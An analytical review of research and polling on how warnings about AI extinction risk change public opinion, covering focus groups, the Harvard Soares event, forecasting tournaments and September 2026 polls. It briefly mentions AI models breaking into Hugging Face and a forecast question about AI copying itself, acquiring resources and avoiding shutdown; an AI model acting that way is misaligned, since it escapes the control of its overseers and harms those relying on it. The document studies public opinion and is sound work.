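Much of the argument over disclosure is about whether people trust the speaker, especially a company leader who may seem to be advertising. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same message and varying only who it is attributed to. No published randomised experiment seems to have done this with messages about extinction risk.

The closest experiment is about AI's electricity use and pollution. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made very little difference. But both are outsiders to the industry, so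 this result is weak evidence of how people would react to a chief executive or to someone who had just resigned in protest.

A series of focus groups in the summer of 2026 addressed the subject more directly, but with a weaker design. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes this effort to find the most persuasive case for AI safety rules. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

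In late July, the script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and people began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

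Engagious concluded that a real example persuades people where a warning from an executive does not. That may well be right, but Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts. The sessions took place weeks apart, and other parts of the script also changed. For example, the August script included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction and left out an unpopular claim that AI was making people dumber. A handful of focus groups also includes too few people to measure an effect.

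In the July sessions, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. If the same is true of the wider public, people don't have to believe in extinction risk to support many of the rules that worried researchers want.

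The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. Their trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. This suggests a professor would be a better messenger than a chief executive, but people are not very good at predicting what will persuade them. The AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* who found Stuart Russell's passage convincing might have found the argument just as convincing under someone else's name.

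### Telling people that experts agree

Climate researchers have spent more than a decade testing messages that report how many experts hold a belief, usually that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the belief that scientists agree is a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn of the agreement become more convinced themselves, then more worried, and finally more supportive of action.

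Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs, worry or support for action. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of such a message about climate change on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 68th percentile. It raised their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to the 52nd or 54th percentile. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The average effect was 0.55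 standard deviations on perceived agreement and 0.12 on people's own beliefs.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that the message had not clearly changed people's own beliefs or which policies they supported. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that the message affects those outcomes by changing how much agreement people perceive, so a direct comparison understates its effect. Their answer has the same problem as Johanna's explanation of why articles increased support for regulation, because the experimenters randomly assigned the message but not the belief that was supposed to produce the effect.

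If messages about AI extinction risk had the same effects, people would readily learn that many researchers take the risk seriously, become slightly more worried themselves, and hardly change their views on policy. However, there are reasons to expect different effects, and they don't all support the same prediction.

AI researchers don't agree about extinction risk, so nobody can truthfully tell the public that 97% of them hold a particular view of it. Four or five in ten of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, which is startling but not a consensus. A sceptic could cite, just as accurately, the survey Karanam helped to analyse, in which only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. An honest message about expert opinion would have to include both findings.

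*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) also found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, because they perceived AI scientists' work as causing unintended consequences. This could make people discount what AI scientists say, or it could make a warning easier to believe by confirming what people already suspect. Political ideology predicted views of AI science much less well than views of climate science, so a message about AI may meet less partisan resistance. Većkalov and colleagues also found that news of scientific agreement had more effect on people who were less familiar with it, and presumably far fewer people have heard what AI researchers think about extinction than have heard the 97% figure on climate change.

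The only published experiments on expert agreement about AI seem to be about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, based on the gateway model, in which telling people about scientific consensus increased their support for AI. This suggests that people will accept some of what scientists say about AI, but they may accept reassurance about a useful technology more readily than a warning that it could kill everyone.

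### When the number is lower than people expect

One of AI Impacts' eleven arguments was that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. This appeal to experts was the least effective of the eleven at raising people's estimates of the probability of extinction. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about extinction often cite expert opinion.

A commenter offered a good explanation for why the appeal to experts failed to alarm participants. Before reading anything, participants gave an average probability of 24% and a median of 11%, so many who believed the experts' figure of 5% may have had reason to lower their own estimates.

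This could also be luck, because there were only about 45 readers and one of the eleven arguments had to finish last. But if the explanation is right, telling the public what the median researcher believes might lower the average person's estimate, since the American public's median estimate in 2023 was 15%, three times the typical researcher's. It might also raise the estimates of the many people who had put the risk at zero or 1%. A poll that reported only the average could miss both changes.

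Disclosure might affect people's concern differently from their risk estimates. Hearing the people who build AI put the chance of extinction at 5% could alarm some people more than their own guess of 15% did. Experimenters would need to measure estimates and concern separately to find out.

### Experiments nobody has published

No published study seems to have varied only the probability in a statement about extinction risk, for example by showing some participants 1%, others 5% or 25%, and others no number. Nor has anyone compared a bare statement of belief with the same statement followed by reasons. These would be the two most direct tests of disclosure, because nearly all the main public statements have left out the probability and most have given few reasons.

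An experiment could also help settle whether blunt warnings work better than mild ones. Soares and his opponents have relied on anecdotes in this dispute. Nobody has randomly assigned people to hear either a blunt or a mild version from the same speaker, then asked them about both the bill and the danger.

None of the experiments on extinction messages reports surveying participants again a week or a month later. Only AI Impacts tested the effect of a rebuttal, and only with a few dozen people. Researchers have mostly measured willingness to act by asking people what they would do. They could instead count how many people write to a legislator or donate part of their payment for taking part.

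Such experiments would need to be much larger than most of those so far. An experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size found for beliefs in the climate research. Wilson had 25 per group and AI Impacts about 45. Larger experiments should still be affordable, since Wilson paid Prolific about $1.57 for each participant, and at that price four groups of 1,570 would cost just under $10,000.

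## Studies of people before and after they hear the case

In most of those experiments, people spent a few minutes on a headline or a page of text. People who come to believe that AI could kill everyone have usually spent much longer on the subject and heard some objections answered. A few studies come closer to this, with participants hearing the case at length and answering the same questions before and after. These studies have no comparison group, so they can show that people's answers changed but not, on their own, why.

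### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

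*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous online survey. About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after it. Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. This assumption could raise the answers of anyone who expects governments to step in.

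The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

The size of the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the argument:

| Heard before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
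|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing, also moved up. The fall among the ten self-described experts comes from two people, far too few to show that experts in general become less worried. The trend across the other groups is better supported, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who was surprised by how much they learned from the talk might have decided they had known very little beforehand, which alone could produce part of the trend.

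The survey also measured changes coarsely. People chose one of seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%), and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A move from 39% to 41% would therefore count as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. The ranges differ in width, so one step counts as 20 points in the middle of the scale but less at the ends. The median's rise from 50% to 70% was a single step.

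Still, people barely crossing a boundary can't explain the whole rise in the mean. For the mean to rise as much as it did, the 29 people who moved up must have gained at least 21 points each on average. One step is worth at most 20 points, so some of them moved two steps or more.

The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. An audience that has just spent an hour with a guest speaker can easily guess which answer he would like, and anonymity reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to give it. A second audience that heard an equally engaging talk about, say, AI and music would have given Kestin and Soares a comparison.

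The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and their mean estimate beforehand was three times that of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' version of the question. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the one-sentence statement that extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. Agreement could have risen further in a less worried audience, but that audience might also have been harder to convince.

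Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the answers from the remaining 89 make the event look more persuasive than it was.

Finally, the speaker co-wrote the paper and has long argued that blunt warnings work. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study with a different speaker, and to ask the audience again a month later, which Kestin and Soares did not do. It is no reason to doubt the figures, some of which don't help his case, such as the fall among experts.

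### Readers and viewers in two countries

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns partly through newspapers, and in 2021 it got articles into two Dutch national papers, *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*. In 2023 it tested whether media coverage of AI risk changes people's minds. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific and divided them among ten surveys of 50. Everyone in a survey read the same news article or watched the same video. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

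After reading an article or watching a video, an average of 40% of people either added AI to their list or ranked it higher, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. The mean probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

The 40% is weak evidence that people changed their minds. Someone who lists causes of extinction again right after watching a video about AI and extinction may write "AI" only because it is fresh in their memory. The scoring was also one-sided, because the Observatory grouped people who moved AI down their list with people who left it where it was. Some people give different answers whenever a survey repeats a question, and with this scoring their inconsistency could only make the articles and videos look more effective.

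The mean probability rose by 6.8 points, a measure that avoids this flaw because falls offset rises. That is close to the rise at Harvard, although the Observatory's participants started from a much lower estimate, and about five times the average rise that AI Impacts got from its short arguments. The Observatory's material may have been more persuasive because it was longer or livelier, or the participants may have been more eager to give the expected answer.

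The Observatory did not check whether the change lasted. In its report on its 2021 work, it cited research in which 15–20% of readers changed their opinion after reading an opinion article and about half of those changes persisted. If changes in opinion about AI persist at a similar rate, roughly three points of the increase would remain.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a follow-up study that used more articles and videos and added a 0–10 scale of concern. For *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the group asked Americans about a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, again before and after giving them information. It has since summarised its past studies as showing that people aware of the risk often support far-reaching regulation such as a pause, and that some who are unaware of it do too. This fits the polls,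 in which many people wanted stricter rules for reasons other than extinction.

### Months of argument between forecasters

Readers of a single article and the audience at Harvard heard mainly from people who were worried that AI could cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran two projects in which worried and unworried people argued with each other for months.

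The first was a tournament with 169 participants that ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events. Participants gave their first estimates privately, then debated in teams, and FRI paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. The tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI.

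*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second study, a smaller collaboration in April and May 2023. It had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and people who knew the field well. They read, wrote and debated for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on this while the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for a million years. Unlike most definitions, this excludes a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI.

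| Group | Risk from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 6% | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but only because the experts halved their estimate. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which took them further from the experts. Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects, gave the initial figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He did not want to put much weight on the convergence, since news about AI safety at the time might have reassured the experts. A commenter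 on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so some of the change may reflect who stayed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

In the 2023 collaboration, at least 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. But every sceptic began at 3% or less and finished at 2% or less. In the Harvard survey, the sceptics would all have chosen "under 5%" both times and been counted as unchanged.

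Few of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the sceptics. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to respond to AI more seriously than they expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public awareness "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". The statement was presumably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which came out the day before the project ended. A disclosure meant to alarm people seems to have made one well-informed person more hopeful, because it made a slowdown more likely. If members of the public reason the same way, a successful warning could reduce their estimates of the risk, and would look like a failure if pollsters asked only for a probability.

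Another of the six moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that most people would survive. That person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe fell, even though they may have been just as worried about losing control.

### Why they still disagreed

After the tournament, some critics thought its participants had not properly heard the case for concern. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suspected that many were new to the arguments and that a couple of months of discussion, with dozens of other questions to answer, was too little. He quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. McCluskey had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and could not get colleagues who dismissed AI as hype to look closely at why he disagreed. His main success was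 with someone who believed nobody knew how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

Appeals to authority seem to have been less persuasive. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and neither would make any progress.

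The 2023 collaboration addressed most of these criticisms. Its participants concentrated on AI, had far more time and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150, so ignorance of the arguments does not explain their disagreement well.

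However, the way FRI chose participants made agreement unlikely. The sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and finished with estimates below 1%, and FRI sought out concerned participants whose estimates it expected to be above 10%. People with less settled views might well have changed their estimates more. A person can also summarise an argument accurately without taking it seriously, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

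FRI then asked participants to find "cruxes", questions about the next few years whose answers would change their estimates and might explain the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Engagious's 2026 focus groups reacted similarly to the Hugging Face break-in.

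The two sides were much closer in their forecasts for the distant future. Both put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

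Reasoning may not explain all of the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when nobody will be able to prove people wrong for decades, they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions that the two groups may differ in personality, since the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines.

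Both groups in the collaboration also said their estimates would change a good deal if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that surprising new evidence has appeared. If so, a public warning from a fellow sceptic may influence informed sceptics more than one from someone who has been worried for years.

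This kind of stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% described some change in belief and 24% described none. Most of the rest said it was complicated, and very few had abandoned their original theory.

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When Hadshar's forecasters divided an extra $10,000 among dangers to humanity, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. Karger wondered whether participants in the projects had argued about the wrong thing, and whether the two sides might have agreed on common-sense policies if someone had asked.

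### Are newcomers learning, or hearing one side?

Across these studies, people new to the argument tend to become more worried, while those who know it well mostly stay near their original position. The difference could simply reflect learning. Someone who has never considered that training might leave an AI system with the wrong goals has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk on hearing about it, but someone who took it into account years ago has no reason to adjust for it again.

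Kestin and Soares favour this interpretation. They point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and that confidence increased most among those who had heard only a little before. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. But hearing one capable advocate is likely to make a listener more confident even if the advocate is wrong.

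Newcomers may instead have changed their views because they did not know the best counterarguments. Kestin raised serious objections, but Soares had the chance to answer them, and nobody on stage defended the opposite view as their own. People who had followed the debate for years could supply the missing counterarguments themselves. In AI Impacts' small poll, people who read counterarguments alongside an argument were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them.

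The Harvard results give this second interpretation some support. Before the event, people who had heard little about the argument gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard a lot. Afterwards, the least familiar people tended to give the highest estimates. If they had only been learning what the others already knew, their estimates should have ended up about the same as the others'. The support is limited because the groups were small and the better-informed attendees may have been wrong not to change their estimates.

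The comparison with FRI's forecasters is even rougher, because they differed from the Harvard audience in much more than knowledge. They argued with opponents instead of listening to a guest, and many had firm opinions that they had already defended in public or in the tournament. Informed people can also change their minds. Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% because the tournament's forecasters gave much lower figures, although he found several of their arguments weak.

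A fairer test would have newcomers hear both Soares and an equally well-prepared sceptic, in random order, and survey them again some weeks later. If their estimates of extinction risk were still higher than before the talks, it would be much harder to argue that they had only been swayed by hearing one side.

Complete newcomers to the idea of AI extinction risk are becoming less common. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes surveys the group has run since December 2022, using online samples of about 300 people. The group counts people as aware if they list AI, robots or computers among the three most likely causes of human extinction. About 7% of Americans did so in the early surveys and 34% in the latest, reported in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. But people can list AI because of a film or a news report without having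 heard why a system might resist correction, so most Americans are probably still newcomers to the argument itself.

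## The September 2026 warnings and the polls that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human writing. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Coxon, the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

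Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him 83 minutes later. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

These three sentences contain more information than any of the open letters since 2015. Hubinger named the outcome (everyone dies), a probability, a period and a reason while still working for the company. He agreed with Coxon less closely than it might seem, because Coxon's deadline was about four years away and Hubinger's estimate covers ten. Someone could put the risk above 10% over ten years but think it small before 2030.

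Other current and former staff followed within two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She said there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks from self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers think their own work could kill everyone. These statements don't show how many researchers hold such views.

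Some of the people who joined in were worried about something other than extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left Google DeepMind because of the power AI companies were accumulating, according to Common Dreams. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counts Christiano's statement as support for a warning of extinction, although people could survive a permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, however, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

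By about 10 September, X had counted 24.1 million views of Coxon's post about the end of the decade and 40.2 million of Hubinger's reply. Hubinger's reply got half as many likes as Coxon's post but more than three times as many responses, so it may have started more arguments. X counts repeat views and views from every country. Even if each of the 40 million views had come from a different American adult, that would be only about 15% of adults, so most Americans who heard the warnings must have heard them from the news.

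Coxon appeared on CNN the next evening and said that he was less afraid of today's models than of AI being used to make itself more intelligent. That Saturday he told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at buying rural property. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reported his worst-case timeline as two years, or as little as six months in one scenario with swarms of AI agents. By the end of the month, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) had described parents who wondered whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up.

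### Executives, the president and the charge of marketing

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities improve. The heads of rival companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". They agreed about the pace of development, which did not require them to accept Hubinger's 10%.

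When a reporter in Dallas asked President Trump on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any," and said he was concerned about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI". Two days later he said that "very negative forces" were raising concerns about things that wouldn't happen, and soon afterwards he was calling fears of extinction a hoax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given a different reason for carrying on, which was that the Chinese would not pause. A person could accept Bessent's argument and still think the danger is serious, because the argument is about whether one country can reduce the risk by stopping alone.

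Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the *Guardian* that *Terminator* scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms. But Wachter may have been right about that week's news coverage, since extinction took up a great deal of space and airtime. Nobody seems to have measured which stories it displaced.

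Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch, especially as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Coxon had anticipated this, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still give it up once the share sale had raised billions. That is a reasonable question, because anyone can make such an offer on X without having to act on it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, and a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to arrange for a departing researcher to accuse it of gambling with people's lives.

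The suspicion carries more weight against the companies themselves. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company's lobbying helps show whether its executives are sincere, because a company that supports a binding rule gives something up, but it can't show whether they are right about the danger.

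### The polls

Coxon's thread looks like a good opportunity for a natural experiment, in which researchers use an event they did not arrange as if they had arranged it. Warnings about extinction suddenly reached far more people than usual, and at a known time. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the thread, with nothing else happening in between that could have changed people's answers.

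The first large poll after the warnings was Politico's, which Public First conducted online between 13 and 15 September. Of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. The 63% included 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. While 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, 31% preferred to continue for the benefits.

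This poll doesn't support the headline of Landymore's (2026) article about it, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Four in ten of those in the 63% chose "moderate", a word terrified people don't usually use to describe a danger. The word also doesn't imply any particular probability.

Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow down but not stop. They were optimistic about some of AI's effects, such as scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

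In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 38% of adults said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

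An Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly (AP report in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). The day before, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

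| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
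| Reuters/Ipsos | Published 7 October | Whether the administration and Congress take AI risks seriously enough | Most voters say no |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

### Why 53% and 63% are not a rise

SmarterArticles concluded that the September warnings "did move the numbers" and that "the belief rose on cue". In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and eleven months later a Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. These figures are not directly comparable, because people can see a moderate risk of an outcome without thinking it likely.

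Chance does not explain the ten-point gap, because random variation between samples of 1,770 and 2,064 people would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points. But a sampling calculation can't show whether people changed their minds or the pollsters asked for something different.

The questions differ enough to produce the gap by themselves. Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, and Politico asked how large the risk was. Someone who put the chance at 15% would have told Yahoo/YouGov that it was not likely and told Politico that the risk was moderate, or even significant. That person would count towards the 63% but not the 53% without having changed their mind.

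The direction of the apparent trend also depends on which categories are compared. In the 2025 poll, 20% chose the strongest answer, "very likely", while 17% chose the strongest answer in Politico's poll, "almost certain". Comparing only these figures could suggest that fear of extinction fell by three points after the warnings.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This pollster and the other two asked different questions, which is a much simpler explanation for their different results than a change in opinion. Read as a trend, the three polls would mean that belief in the danger halved in about seven months and then more than doubled in three.

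Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest of the September figures for a threat to humanity, but it came from the most weakly worded question. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. When YouGov asked a similarly weak question in August 2023, three years before Coxon resigned, about three-quarters of Democrats and Republicans agreed that AI could someday threaten the human race.

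Making the same mistake with polls about a pause would suggest that the warnings reduced support for one. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, and they supported it by 68% to 25%. The firm published the result on 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, so it probably finished most or all of its interviews before the posts had spread. Politico then found 48% in favour of a pause. Hardly anyone would believe that a week of warnings that AI could kill everyone cut support for a pause by 20 points, and the supposed ten-point rise in fear rests on the same kind of comparison.

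### The questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac University asked Americans in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good.

If each poll interviewed 1,000 people, a two-point fall could be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people in each poll. With p at 0.54 and n at 1,000, this is 4.4 percentage points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two. Each poll would need about 4,800 people for a two-point change to exceed the margin of error, and slightly more in practice because pollsters weight their samples to match the population.

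Quinnipiac's figures show no detectable change and make a large rise unlikely. This is useful evidence, since many people had expected a dramatic shift. But the question is about daily life, and someone could come to believe that AI may kill everyone within ten years without changing their view of how it affects them day to day. For example, the people who posted the September warnings presumably found AI very useful at work.

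Opinion moved much more before the warnings than after them. The share who expected more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, according to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). An increase in worry between September 2025 and September 2026 could easily reflect this earlier trend.

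YouGov's question about "the end of the human race" suits the purpose better because it concerns extinction and the company has asked it since April 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by mid-September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, since random variation would rarely produce a change of more than nine points even if each poll had included only 250 liberals.

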